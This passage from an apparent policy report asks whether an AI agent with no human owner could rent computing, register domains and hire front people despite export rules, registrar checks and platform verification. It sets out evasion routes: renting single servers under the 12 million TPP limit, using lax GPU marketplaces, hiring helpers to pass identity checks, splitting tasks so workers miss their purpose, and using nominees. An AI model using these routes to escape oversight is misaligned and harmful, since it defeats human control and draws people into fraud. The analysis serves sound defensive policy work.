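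### Remote access to chips abroad

Since October 2022, American export controls have kept Chinese companies from buying the most advanced American AI chips, but many have rented them in other countries instead. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that such remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027 (Singh, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*). On 15 November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security released an interim final rule to stop data centres in third countries from being used to get around the controls (BIS, 2026). The rule took effect when it was published four days later, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027 (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

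The rule uses total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it is processing. An H100 performs about 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989.5 × 16, or 15,832. The aggregate TPP of a group of chips is the sum of their individual TPPs.

A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to a foreign data centre if it knows the centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million aggregate TPP to companies from certain countries. This covers companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in one of 22 countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. Data centres that share work over a network as a single system count together, so an operator cannot avoid the limit just by dividing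 the chips among several buildings.

Knowing of a prohibited use includes being aware that it is highly probable, and the supplier has to ask questions. National Law Review (2026) describes this diligence as two layers deep, because the supplier must also find out how the data centre checks its own customers, including who owns or controls them. If the data centre refuses to answer or cannot answer adequately, the supplier is presumed to know of the prohibited use unless it can resolve the doubt before going ahead. The questions may extend further, because the licence requirement can also apply when a permitted customer uses the computing to train or supply models for a company from a targeted country, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

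A foreign operator that installs chips for permitted customers needs a licence if it later rents them to targeted companies above the limit. The operator is responsible even if it had no part in importing the chips, and the rule has no exception for foreign data centres run by American companies, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes. Operators that were already above the limit have 90 days from 19 November to get a licence to continue. One exception covers systems used only to rank, filter or recommend products and content, as a shopping site does, provided the supplier reports the arrangement.

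A separate rule requires a licence to export the chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because the bureau considers the risk of diversion from these countries unacceptable, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Recipients with an American headquarters or parent are exempt, subject to monthly reports. According to Holland & Knight, exports to the United Arab Emirates also need a licence, except for transactions involving only approved entities.

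The US government had already used a similar method in January, when a rule published in the Federal Register (2026) set conditions for licences to export certain chips to China itself. One condition is that the recipient must use rigorous know-your-customer (KYC) procedures to prevent unauthorised remote access.

A legal challenge could overturn some or all of the November rule. WilmerHale notes that under the bureau's earlier guidance, renting out computing capacity was not subject to its export regulations because the provider ships nothing to the user. The bureau also supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would have extended its authority to such services, but Congress has not passed it. The 2024 proposal on customer identification relies instead on emergency economic powers, so the government might still be able to require identity checks even if a court struck down the November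 rule.

The rule has little direct effect on an agent without a principal. The agent has no headquarters, and any company it used could be in a country that the rule does not target. According to National Law Review, the rule also does not cover chips inside the United States, because nobody has exported them. The rule may have a useful side effect abroad. The 12 million limit applies to the combined total for all the targeted companies that a data centre serves, so a centre near the limit has to know where even its small customers come from. Some operators may decide to ask all customers who owns them. An agent with no owner to name might fail that check, though one with a plausible human owner from a permitted country would pass.

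### One server against the limit

National Law Review converted the limit into hardware. The last column below follows from its figures.

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed 12 million | Eight-chip server as a share of the limit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 | 1.1% |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 | 1.4% |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 | 2.4% |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 | 3.6% |

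The limit is very high for an agent but low by the standards of recent export policy. The previous administration's AI Diffusion Rule would have let each customer receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, though the Commerce Department never enforced the rule and has now rescinded it.

An agent first needs enough memory to hold its model. A very large model, with a trillion parameters, takes up 2,000 gigabytes if each parameter occupies 16 bits. Developers often round the parameters to 4 bits, which reduces the total to 500 gigabytes, usually with some loss of quality. The model then fits on a server with eight H100s, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each and 640 in total. That leaves 140 gigabytes for the text the model is working on and other overheads. Real models of this size can need more, because developers often keep some parameters at higher precision, but many capable models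 are much smaller.

The server therefore runs a trillion-parameter model while using about 1% of the limit. A targeted company could rent 94 such servers, each with its own copy of the model, and still stay just under 12 million TPP. Each server can also handle several requests at once, so there could be more agents at work than copies.

TPP is also a poor guide to this kind of use because it measures speed and ignores memory. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 but nearly twice the memory, at 141 gigabytes, so an eight-chip H200 server can hold a model nearly twice as large while counting for the same 1.1%. Speed matters in training because developers want to finish in months, but an agent that can work slowly needs much less of it.

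Rules designed to detect large foreign training runs therefore miss the rental an agent would make to keep itself running. Lowering the limit would not be a sensible remedy, because it would have to fall about 95-fold to catch a single H100 server and would then cover an enormous number of ordinary businesses. The limit would also still apply only to companies from the targeted countries. A check meant to find agents without principals has to depend on whether the provider can establish who the customer is, whatever the size of the order.

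### Could providers keep an agent from paying?

People disagree about whether such a check would work. One view is that paying for computing is among the easiest things to prevent, because the machines are physical and hard to hide in large numbers. Few companies supply advanced chips, and most of the chips are in data centres that depend on electricity, maintenance and future deliveries. A government can give orders to data centres on its own territory, and the United States can also put pressure on those abroad. The November rule does this by making further chip supplies depend on answers about customers. Egan and Heim suggest that the threat of withholding chips could ultimately be used to enforce identity checks in other countries. Arbel and colleagues point out that an agent cannot run without computing, so this pressure looks decisive.

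The opposing view is that the agent needs little computing power. Providers may know the buyer of 8,000 GPUs personally, but they rent out single servers automatically to many customers, and the agent needs only one willing provider. A front person can pass the check with their real identity, and a legitimate customer can rent a machine and let somebody else use it. The threat to withhold new chips is also less effective against a small operator satisfied with the chips it has.

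Smaller GPU marketplaces connect people who own spare machines with people who want to rent them, often for an hour or a day. Many let a customer open an account with an email address and prepay by card, and some accept cryptocurrency. Their terms commonly require truthful registration details and allow the company to suspend an account, but requiring a real name is much weaker than verifying it. A card payment adds some protection because a bank will usually have identified the cardholder. A cryptocurrency payment may too, if it passes through a processor that identifies its users. Otherwise, the marketplace may know only an email address and the wallet that paid.

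Much of the disagreement comes from different definitions of stopping an agent. Keeping one determined agent off every suitable server would require nearly universal checks, including at marketplaces that earn money by making rental quick. Limiting how far an agent can spread is more realistic. A thousand copies of the trillion-parameter model, each on its own server, would need 8,000 H100s. If the agent ordered them together, it would face the negotiations and scrutiny that Egan and Heim describe. If it spread the order over hundreds of accounts, it would need hundreds of identities or a few very careless suppliers, and each account would give someone another chance to notice a pattern.

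Cost also limits growth. At an assumed price of $2 per GPU per hour, one eight-chip server costs about $2,700 a week, more than 13 times the earnings of the blogging agent mentioned earlier. An agent with that income would have to use a much smaller model, steal, or find better-paid work. Checks that pushed it towards more expensive suppliers would widen the gap between its income and its costs.

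The result also depends on when governments act. After a serious incident, they could order providers to verify existing customers again and suspend those who did not respond. Providers could do this quickly only if they already had the staff, the software and a reliable record of who rented what. A provider that had never collected names would have to contact all its small customers at once, and would probably cut off many legitimate businesses while waiting for replies.

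## Registering domain names

Other computers reach a rented server through its internet address, a string of numbers. If the provider suspends the server and the agent moves to another, the address changes and anyone who relied on it loses contact. The holder of a domain name such as example.com can avoid this by pointing the name at the new server. A domain name also lets customers find the agent's website again and makes other mail systems more likely to accept its email.

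### The registration chain

The holder of a domain name, called the registrant, gets it from a registrar such as GoDaddy or Namecheap, sometimes through a reseller. The registrar enters the name in the database of a registry, the one organisation that runs a given ending, such as .com or .dk. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a non-profit in Los Angeles, accredits the registrars that sell names under generic endings such as .com and sets their duties by contract. Country endings such as .dk follow national law and their registries' own rules.

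The registrar usually knows the most about the customer, because it holds the account, the payment details and the contact details the registrant supplied. The registry records the name, its dates, its registrar and the servers it depends on, and often the registrant's details. Part of this record is public through a directory called WHOIS, but registrars commonly hide the personal details.

The registrar and the registry can each suspend a name by removing it from the list computers use to look up where names lead. The website and email then stop working under that name, although the registrant still holds it. The server keeps running, since only the company that hosts it can switch it off. An agent could therefore go on working, but its customers could no longer find it.

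### What ICANN requires

ICANN's 2013 contract requires registrars to verify a new registrant's email address or telephone number within 15 days, as SiliconANGLE's *ICANN To Require Verification to Register New Web Domains* (2013) reported. If the registrar cannot do so in time, it must disable the domain name, according to Webnames.ca's *Registrant Agreement and Email Verification*. The check confirms that a person or some software receives the messages, so an agent with a mailbox can pass it.

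Few registrars do much more before a purchase. *INFERMAL* (Nosyk, Korczyński and colleagues, 2025), an ICANN-funded study of domain names used for phishing, tested what 31 registrars check. Twenty-six sent a confirmation email, but only six verified that a telephone number worked and only seven objected to a postcode with missing digits.

Since April 2024, registrars and registries have also had to act when they have good evidence of domain name system (DNS) abuse. ICANN's *Final Issue Report on DNS Abuse Mitigation* (2025) gives the contractual definition, which covers malware, networks of hijacked computers, phishing, the redirection of users to fake sites, and spam that delivers any of these. An agent that sells blog posts under its own domain does none of these things, and having no principal is not DNS abuse either, so this requirement would not oblige a registrar that discovered such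 an agent to suspend it.

### What European law adds

The European Union's NIS2 directive, a cybersecurity law, requires more. Under Article 28, registries and registrars must record each domain name, its registration date and the registrant's name, email address and telephone number (CircleID, *Demystifying Art. 28 NIS2*, 2024). They must also publish their procedures for verifying that the data are accurate and complete. However, Article 28 does not specify who must verify the data, which details they must check or how, as SIDN, the Dutch registry, points out in *Uniform implementation of NIS2 article 28 remains a long way off*.

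Member states have filled these gaps in different ways and at different speeds. Most missed the October 2024 deadline for passing national laws, according to Taylor and McCarthy's *NIS2 Cooperation Group guidance*. Germany's law took effect in December 2025, and Austria's was due to follow on 1 October 2026, according to nic.at's *NIS2 and NISG2026*. Punktum dk, the Danish registry, explains that a Danish order that applies from January 2026 requires only an email or telephone check at registration, and that a name can work for 72 hours before the check if an immediate one is technically impossible. The guidance from the member states' cooperation group is not binding. The DNS Research Federation warns that uneven rules may lead to forum shopping, where customers or companies choose the most convenient country.

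Some companies check more than whether a customer's mailbox works. The German hosting company Hetzner arranged for a verification firm to check new customers' identities, according to webhosting.today's *NIS2 is reshaping hosting whether you are ready or not* (2026). Because Hetzner also rents out servers, these checks could affect an agent more than the rule on domain names does. The unfinished 2024 US proposal on cloud customers, whose draft also covered domain resolution services, might have had a similar effect.

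### Where phishers register their names

Nosyk and colleagues studied why malicious registrations cluster at certain registrars and endings. They extracted about 108,000 domain names from 534,000 web addresses reported on three phishing blocklists between August 2023 and January 2024. To exclude legitimate names that criminals had hijacked, they kept only names registered within 90 days before being reported and suspended within a month afterward. They had daily data on prices and services for 14,474 of these names, spread over 31 registrars and 165 endings.

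Their main model is a negative binomial regression, which suits counts that vary widely. It estimates the number of malicious names at each combination of registrar and ending, such as .top names sold by NameSilo. The logarithm of the expected count is a constant plus the sum of 14 features, each multiplied by its coefficient, so a one-unit rise in a feature with coefficient *b* multiplies the expected count by e^*b*. The coefficient for letting customers register names or open accounts through an application programming interface (API), which software can use without a web form, is about 1.6. The expected number of malicious names is therefore roughly five times as high (e^1.6 ≈ 5) where an API is available.

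| Feature of the registrar or ending | Associated change in malicious names |
|---|---:|
| Registration or account creation through an API | +401% |
| Each dollar of discount | +49% |
| Cryptocurrency accepted | +30% |
| Each dollar off the registration price | +6.6% |
| Restrictions on who may register | −63% |
| Email or telephone verified before purchase | −70% |
| Bank transfers accepted | −74% |
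| Free security certificates | −81% |

In the study's regression, the 49% applies to discounts, although the abstract applies it to any reduction in fees. The ordinary price has a much weaker association. Phishing names still cost less on average, at $4.71 against $8.62 for benign ones, according to ICANN's *Insights and Clarifications on the INFERMAL Study* (2025).

According to the same ICANN document, these figures are correlations and do not establish what would happen if a registrar changed one policy. The last row of the table shows why. Most phishing sites use security certificates, so giving them away is unlikely to drive phishers off, and registrars that do so probably differ in some other way. None of the 14 features measures how many names a registrar sells in total, so part of the API figure may arise because large registrars offer APIs and have more customers of every kind. The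 restrictions feature combines 14 separate rules, so the 63% is not an estimate for identity checks alone.

In a second model, which compares the malicious names with about 15,400 benign ones, restrictions lower the odds that a name is malicious by about 19%. This is a different measure from the 63%, but it suggests that restrictions deter phishers more than they deter other customers. Neither model can show whether the phishers gave up or registered elsewhere.

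The price and automation results also apply less to an agent than to a phisher, who uses up names quickly and needs a steady supply. An agent that wants a stable address may need only one name. The most expensive name in the sample cost $69, far less than the estimated $2,700 a week for an eight-chip server. Restricting APIs would slow an agent that wanted hundreds of names, but an agent that can use an ordinary website could still buy one through the registrar's form.

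### Before and after identity checks

The best-documented policy change took place in China. For much of 2007 and 2008, a .cn name cost one yuan, about 10 to 15 US cents, and required few documents. From 14 December 2009, the Chinese registry required paper documents, validated them and limited registrations by individuals, and the lowest price rose to about $10. Liu, Levchenko and colleagues (2011), in *On the Effects of Registrar-level Intervention*, compared spam before and after these changes. Spammers stopped registering .cn names almost at once, used up the ones they already had over about six weeks, and moved to Russia's .ru. By mid-January 2010, they were registering as many .ru names as they had .cn names, and the total volume of spam had not changed.

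Price and identity checks changed together, so the study cannot separate their effects, but it shows how easily spammers could move. Krebs on Security (2010) reported that Russia planned a similar rule for April 2010. The rule does not seem to have driven spammers out quickly. In an August after the planned start, a security firm found that .ru names made up a third of the distinct domains in spam, according to eWeek's *Russian Spam Domains Increase After China Tightens Domain Registration Rules*.

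Denmark's results look better. DIFO, the organisation responsible for .dk, tightened identity checks from November 2017 for both new and existing customers. According to its *More than 3000 suspected scam web shops closed down*, it closed the names of more than 3,000 suspected scam shops whose holders could not or would not prove who they were. A study DIFO commissioned found 475 suspected shops left in March 2018. After further checks on foreign customers, about 50 remained, or 0.12% of online shops under .dk. These are the registry's own figures and cover only .dk. Given what happened in China, many of the closed shops may well have reopened under another ending.

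The Danish check is also lighter for foreigners. According to Punktum dk's *Data and ID verification of registrants*, residents have 30 days to identify themselves with MitID, the national electronic identity. Foreign registrants have 25 days to send documents if the registry asks for them. Registrants who do not comply lose the use of the name and eventually the registration. However, the registry activates many foreign registrants' names without any identity check, according to *dk*, OpusDNS's guide for software developers.

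Identity checks do not guarantee that a top-level domain will have little abuse. ICANN's clarifications contrast .dk, where abuse is low, with .cn, which also requires identity verification but is among the most abused. The difference may come from how well each registry checks identities, whom it allows to register, or conditions outside the registry.

### Doing without a domain name

A domain name is the easiest to do without of all the things an agent needs from outside. An agent that only buys things, runs its model and sends requests to other companies' servers doesn't need one, because it makes the connections itself. If it sells its work through a marketplace, the marketplace supplies the web address. It can also talk to customers through a messaging platform. These services have rules and can close accounts, but there are many more of them than there are registries for generic domain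 endings, and replacing an account may cost nothing.

Website builders and similar services give customers a free subdomain, a name under the service's own domain. The registrar has no record of the individual user and cannot suspend that user without taking down everyone else on the domain, so only the service can remove an individual page.

Criminals also take over websites that belong to others. *Study on Domain Name System (DNS) Abuse* (2022) found that about 25% of phishing domains and 41% of domains distributing malware probably belonged to legitimate users whose sites criminals had compromised. Those registrants were genuine and would have passed an identity check. Suspending the domain would also cut off the victim's business, so the site's owner or hosting company has to fix the problem, and some hosts ignore complaints.

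Still, *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (2025) reports that phishers register 66.1% of their domains themselves. Presumably they do this because such domains are cheap and convincing, and have no other owner who might notice the phishing. Nosyk and colleagues expect that if registries everywhere introduced strict checks, attackers would turn to stolen identities and compromised websites. An agent could do the same.

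### Suspension and the record left behind

When registrars act on phishing, they can act fast. In the INFERMAL data, names stayed up for an average of 61 minutes after appearing on a blocklist if the researchers had not reported them, and 70 minutes if they had. These averages overstate registrars' usual speed because the sample left out every name still working after a month.

Quick suspension had almost no association with where phishers registered domains, probably because an hour online is enough to steal some passwords. Suspension would do much more harm to an agent that earns money slowly, because the agent would lose the address its customers know, and any accounts registered with email at that domain would become hard to recover. If the agent changed domains often enough to avoid suspension, it would lose most of the benefit of having one.

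Registration records can help investigators even when the registrant's name is false, because the account, payment and servers can connect one domain to others. A registrar that finds a malicious domain does not currently have to look for the customer's other domains. The *DNSAM PDP 1 Initial Report* (2026) from GNSO, the ICANN body that makes policy for generic domain endings, proposes to require that search. Registrars would look for shared accounts, contact details, servers or naming patterns, which they can do without knowing the customer's real identity. The duty would cover only the registrar's own customers, so an agent with domains at three registrars could lose those at one and keep the rest. The proposal is still a draft, and ICANN plans to consider safeguards for APIs separately.

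For an ordinary agent, the record leads to its principal. Since April 2026, agents have been able to open accounts and buy domains at the internet company Cloudflare on behalf of a user who has signed in to the payment company Stripe. According to Cloudflare (2026), Stripe vouches for the user's identity and by default limits the agent's spending to $100 a month with any one provider, and a human must accept Cloudflare's terms. Automated registration was the feature most strongly associated with abuse in the INFERMAL study, but here it comes with a named customer and a spending limit. An agent without a principal would need somebody else's Stripe account to use this route, and investigators could start with the account's owner.

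## Hiring people, and people who lend their names

An agent that cannot pass an identity check may be able to pay someone who can to open a bank account, rent a server or register a domain name for it. The supplier then sees a real customer with real documents, so hiring is a way around every check described so far. Hiring is also a point where an agent can be stopped, because it has to find someone, agree terms and deliver the money, usually through a platform that could ask who is hiring.

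The agent may also apply for remote jobs, which pay far more than blog posts. Individual North Korean IT workers with remote jobs under false identities have earned up to $300,000 a year, according to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*. At the price assumed earlier, that would rent two eight-chip servers for a year.

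### What an employer checks

American employers must examine documents that show each new employee's identity and right to work. They normally inspect the originals in person, but those enrolled in E-Verify, the government's electronic checking system, may examine copies and then see the employee on a live video call. Many employers also buy a background check, which searches criminal and other records for the name and date of birth the applicant gave. The check can show that a suitable person with those details exists, but not that the applicant is that person.

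The duty to examine documents does not cover independent contractors, and a company that uses workers from a staffing agency generally leaves the checks to the agency. Michael Barnhart of the security firm DTEX Systems told CNN that a growing number of agencies unknowingly vouch for North Korean workers and claim to have completed background checks on them (Lyngaas, 2026, *Two Americans sentenced to prison for North Korean tech worker scheme*).

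After hiring someone, an employer usually posts a laptop to their home and pays their salary into a bank account. An AI agent has no home address and would struggle to open an account, so it would need at least one person to receive the laptop and the money.

### What platforms ask of workers and hirers

Gig platforms, which match people with short jobs, generally check workers more closely than the customers who hire them. TaskRabbit runs identity and background checks on American workers, who often enter customers' homes. Upwork may ask freelancers for a government document and a live picture. Customers on either site can usually start hiring with an account and a working payment method. The law adds to this difference because platforms have to report what workers earn. Since 2023, European Union rules have required platforms to collect names, addresses and tax numbers from workers, but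 not from customers.

Amazon Mechanical Turk, a platform for small online tasks, treats workers and the people who hire them more evenly. Its *Participation Agreement* requires workers to have an Amazon account, and those who hire them to have either an Amazon account or an Amazon Web Services account. Nobody may register through several accounts, and Amazon can ask workers or those hiring them for information to verify their identity.

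Newer platforms, built for agents that hire people, mostly check only the people. According to Glama's *mcp-humanpages*, Human Pages shows whether a worker has passed a test of being human, but it activates agents' accounts automatically, and verification is optional for agents and does not affect their access. Gigclaw's *Legal & Policies* (2026) provides for collecting government identity documents from workers before paying them. On KlawWorker, an agent can choose the level of verification a worker must have, from an email address to a government document. These businesses are small and unproven, but an agent without a principal could use them to require identification from workers without providing any itself.

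RentAHuman, the largest of these platforms, had more than 787,000 profiles in December 2026. RentAHuman's *Hire humans for any task* advises hirers to check a worker's verification or let their agent choose. Workers can pay $9.99 a month for a verified account, according to Becher's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are 'Meatworkers'* (2026). An agent can register by itself or link its account to a human operator, according to the setup instructions for RentAHuman's software. The agent's identifier comes from a cryptographic key, so, like a self-held wallet, it requires no name.

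Payment may be a smaller obstacle than it first appeared. API Evangelist's *Rentahuman* lists the stablecoin USDC in addition to the card and bank-transfer networks that JURIST described. An agent that already holds stablecoins could hire people without using a bank, although Circle could still freeze the coins. The site can refuse people. When the lawyer who wrote the JURIST commentary was signing up from Iran, the site said that paid tasks were not available there.

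RentAHuman could require every agent to have a human operator whose identity it verifies. This would exclude agents with no human helper, but an agent with one could register in the helper's name and then hire others. The first helper is the most valuable, because each account they open can make it easier to recruit the next helper.

### A study of tasks on RentAHuman

In *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) collected the 303 tasks publicly visible on the site on 20 February 2026, less than three weeks after it opened. The tasks offered 12,049 places in total, because one task can be open to hundreds of people. Excluding two joke offers of about $1 million, the median pay was $25 per worker, and more than a third of the tasks paid under $10.

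Account identifiers show how each task reached the site. Hirers posted 204 tasks through ordinary web pages and 99 (32.7% of the total) through software channels. Of those 99, 52 came through the site's API and 47 through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect AI agents to outside tools.

Posting a task through a software channel does not prove that an autonomous agent was hiring, as Mehta and Deshkumar acknowledge. A person can write a script that posts tasks, or tell an agent exactly what to post. One account posted 20 tasks with a median gap of 28 seconds, which is good evidence of automation but little evidence of who decided what to ask for. The count could also be too low, since software that operates a browser looks like a web user. Becher describes a Wired journalist's experience on the site, where human founders closely managed supposedly autonomous bots to promote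 their own start-ups. Mehta and Deshkumar's study did not confirm any case of an agent hiring without human direction.

Workers also had no reliable way to tell whether a poster was human. The site labelled the poster as human on 300 of the 303 tasks, including all 99 that came through software channels.

Four tasks were for someone to stand in for another person professionally. The most explicit offered an engineer $60 an hour for about 30 hours, or $1,800, to use somebody else's profile in job interviews and daily team calls. It was submitted through the web form, so a human may well have posted it. A related listing by the same poster received 72 applications.

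Verified accounts were cheaper. Five tasks paid people a few dollars, mostly in cryptocurrency, to sign up with crypto exchanges and similar firms through a referral link and pass the firm's identity check. Another task offered $150 for each verified account on a financial platform, and 35 people applied. Mehta and Deshkumar regard that task as recruiting money mules. For the price of a week on an eight-chip server, an agent could buy 18 accounts at $150 each.

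These are only asking prices. Most places were still empty, and 35 of the 37 tasks that posters had marked as completed showed no place filled. The researchers could not see private messages, so they do not know how many people did the work. One researcher did a harmless social media task and sent proof, but the hirer neither accepted the application nor paid.

Mehta and Deshkumar also tested seven simple rules, which looked for signs such as requests to create accounts or to talk on another messaging service. The rules flagged 52 tasks, 51 of which the researchers considered abusive. They wrote the rules after labelling the same tasks, so the rules would probably do worse on new ones, and a careful poster could evade the rules by rewording a request. The paper's six categories of abuse also contain only 35 tasks, which is hard to reconcile with the 51 abusive tasks that the rules flagged.

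Such rules screen the task and not who posted it, so they are useful against a request for a verified bank account whether a fraudster or an agent wrote it. They would be less useful against legitimate errands that require a person's name. Financial Express' *Beyond the bot* reports that the site's early listings included signing documents and collecting packages that require identification. Blocking all such tasks would remove much of the platform's purpose.

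### The North Korean remote-worker scheme

The best-documented example of workers hiring others to get them past identity checks comes from North Korea, which has deployed thousands of skilled IT workers, many of them in China and Russia. They get remote jobs at American companies under stolen, false or borrowed identities. US residents receive the employers' laptops and keep them connected in their homes, which investigators call laptop farms, so that the work appears to come from inside the United States. Holland & Knight (2026) cites an estimate that these schemes earn the North Korean government $800 million a year.

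Christina Chapman ran a laptop farm in Litchfield Park, Arizona. She helped North Korean workers get jobs at 309 American companies, including a major television network and a carmaker, and the scheme used 68 stolen identities and brought in more than $17 million, according to the IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025). She received wages in her own bank accounts and sent the money abroad. In July 2025 a judge sentenced her to 102 months in prison. He also ordered her to forfeit about $284,000 due to the North Koreans and to pay $176,850, the amount she had charged for her help, according to Fortune (2025).

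One front person was therefore enough to get workers into more than 300 companies. Each company knew where it had sent its own laptop, but not how many others were sending theirs to the same house. The workers also tried to get jobs at two federal agencies, and the IRS describes those attempts as generally unsuccessful. Stricter vetting may be the reason, but two agencies are too few to establish that.

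Later cases follow the same pattern. The table draws on the Justice Department's announcement about Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang, its *Ukrainian National Sentenced in 'Laptop Farm' Scheme*, ITPro's *Two US nationals sentenced for role in prolific fake worker laptop farms*, and Greig's *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms* (2026).

| People who helped | Companies affected | Money earned | What the helpers received | Outcome |
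|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Christina Chapman | 309 in the US | Over $17 million | $176,850 | 102 months |
| Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang | Over 100 | Over $5 million | Nearly $700,000, shared with four others | 108 and 92 months |
| Matthew Knoot and Erick Prince, working separately | Nearly 70 | Over $1.2 million | $89,000 for Prince | 18 months each |
| Oleksandr Didenko, who sold stolen identities | 40 | Not stated | Not stated; agreed to forfeit over $1.4 million | 60 months |
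| Michael Bostelle and Juan Pena | About 70 | Over $3 million | Not stated | Charged in October 2026, not convicted |

Chapman's fee was about 1% of the money the scheme earned, while the Wangs and their four colleagues took about 14%. Even the higher share left most of the income for the people they were hiding. An agent that could do well-paid remote work could afford to pay for similar help.

The Wangs also set up shell companies with bank accounts, which made the workers look like staff of legitimate American businesses. Lyngaas reports that other members of the conspiracy allegedly used background-check firms, which employers pay to screen applicants, to choose whose identities to steal.

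### How investigators found the laptop farms

Official accounts of these cases give more detail about the searches than about what first raised suspicion. Agents searched Chapman's home in October 2023 and seized more than 90 laptops, some with notes recording the associated employer and identity. In October 2024, agents searched eight locations in the Wang investigation and found more than 70 laptops and remote-access devices. That scheme had by then run for about three years. Prosecutors say Bostelle and Pena hosted laptops from 2019 to 2026.

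The searches have since spread to more homes. The Record reports that in June 2025 the FBI searched 21 places in 14 states and seized about 137 laptops. According to Greig, officers went to more than 40 homes in Texas in September 2026 and took 187 laptops and other devices. The average number of devices seized per location fell from about nine in 2024 to fewer than five in 2026. The organisers may be keeping fewer laptops in each place so that they lose fewer in each raid, or investigators may have become better at finding small laptop farms.

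Some employers discover the fraud themselves. ITPro reports that a fake IT worker passed four video interviews and a background check at the cybersecurity company KnowBe4, was hired, and started loading malware as soon as the company's computer arrived. KnowBe4's security software detected this. An AI agent that only did the job would give its employer less reason to investigate.

The scheme has changed in response to tighter hiring checks. The FBI says in an October 2026 notice, quoted by Greig, that North Koreans now pay Americans to appear on camera, attend interviews and verify fraudulent identities. Some Americans also provide urine samples or fingerprints. Freelancers in countries such as Pakistan, India and Nigeria apply for the jobs and do much of the work for a fraction of the salary. An employer that demands a live face or a fingerprint may therefore get a real one from a person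 who will never do the job. The check still has some value, because the fingerprint can lead investigators to the person who gave it.

The comparison with an AI agent is limited because these workers have a government behind them, with managers, money launderers and years of experience. They have also hired people to threaten companies and laptop hosts in person. An agent without a principal would start with none of this, but it could apply for many jobs at once without paying freelancers to fill in the forms.

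### Money mules and nominee directors

Money mules lend a bank account instead of an address. Some know they are helping criminals, while others believe they are processing payments for an employer or helping a friend. Europol coordinates a yearly police operation against them, and banks supply many of the leads. The operation's published results for three years follow.

| Year | Mules identified | Recruiters identified | Arrests |
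|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2021 | 18,351 | 324 | 1,803 |
| 2022 | 8,755 | 222 | 2,469 |
| 2023 | 10,759 | 474 | 1,013 |

Over the three years, police made about 14 arrests for every 100 mules they identified. The proportion of mules arrested is probably lower, since some of those arrested may have been recruiters. The figures do not measure the total number of mules, and they depend on which countries take part and how much effort each makes.

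Police identified about 37 mules for every recruiter. Recruiters are valuable targets because arresting one can cut off a supply of accounts. If an AI agent did the recruiting, police would have no recruiter to arrest and would have to close the agent's messaging accounts and find the mules one by one.

A nominee director appears on the public register as running a company but follows somebody else's instructions. This arrangement can be legal, and company formation agents sell it as a service. It would help an AI agent get a company bank account, because the nominee could pose as the responsible person whom the bank must identify.

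Nominees can serve many companies at once. A British government review in 1998 estimated that residents of Sark, a Channel Island with about 600 people, held around 15,000 directorships. Checking directors' passports would not have helped much, because these were real people using their own names.

Governments have tried to make nominees accountable. In December 2009, Thai authorities found North Korean weapons on a cargo plane in Bangkok. A company registered in Auckland had leased the plane, and its listed director was a nominee. New Zealand later required every company to have a director who lives there, or who lives in Australia and also directs an Australian company, so that the courts could reach someone responsible. Since 2022, the Financial Action Task Force has called on countries to make nominees disclose their status and whom they act for. A nominee who discloses that an AI agent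 controls the company would presumably lose the bank account, so the agent would need a nominee willing to lie.

### Deterring front people

If an agent needs people to front for it, the threat of prison can restrict the agent by deterring them. The North Korean cases give this some support, because the sentences are heavy compared with the rewards. Chapman's fees came to about $21,000 for each year of her prison sentence, and Prince received about $59,000 per year of sentence. Few people would accept those terms if they were certain to be caught, so presumably both expected to get away with it.

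Well-publicised sentences may correct that expectation. Warnings can also help, because a person who has received one can no longer plausibly claim ignorance. American agencies send letters to many suspected money mules, telling them that they are moving criminal money and could be prosecuted if they continue. This stops some mules who had not understood what they were doing, without a trial.

The threat of prosecution does little to deter people who don't realize they are helping to commit a crime. Criminal liability also usually requires intent, knowledge or recklessness. The Justice Department acknowledges that the North Korean schemes use both "witting and unwitting" helpers, and Heiner, a researcher with the Security Alliance, found the workers recruiting both kinds outside North Korea. According to the JURIST commentary, an agent could divide a harmful project into tasks so small that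 no worker sees its purpose. Each worker might honestly believe the job was harmless, and prosecutors might have no one to charge.

People who lend their identity can less plausibly claim ignorance than people who run errands. Someone who photographs a shopfront has little reason for suspicion, but opening a bank account for a stranger or sitting an interview in another person's name requires lying to a bank or an employer. The helpers an agent most needs to get through identity checks are therefore also the easiest to deter. Cover stories make them somewhat harder to deter. According to the FBI notice, North Koreans look for Americans under financial stress and often claim to be Chinese or other East Asian nationals who need a temporary American presence, or eastern Europeans displaced by the war in Ukraine.

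The supply of potential helpers is also large. In March 2026 RentAHuman had more than 590,000 registered workers and 11,300 tasks, and people had completed about 5,500 jobs, according to Becher. Most of those workers would probably refuse to lend their identities, but an agent needs only a few who agree. iTnews' *US raids 40 laptop farms for North Korean IT workers* reports that researchers expected the raids in Texas to disrupt North Korea's operation only briefly. Deterrence may raise what front people charge without removing the supply, and commissions of 1% to 14% leave room to pay them more.

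Helpers abroad are harder for American authorities to reach. Eight people charged alongside the Wangs remain at large, and the State Department has offered up to $5 million for information. In October 2026 the Treasury sanctioned two Russians whom it accuses of laundering about $3.5 million each for North Korean companies (Greig, 2026, *US sanctions Russians, North Koreans for laundering IT worker earnings*). Sanctions can cut such people off from American banks and customers, but they may not matter much to someone who deals with neither.

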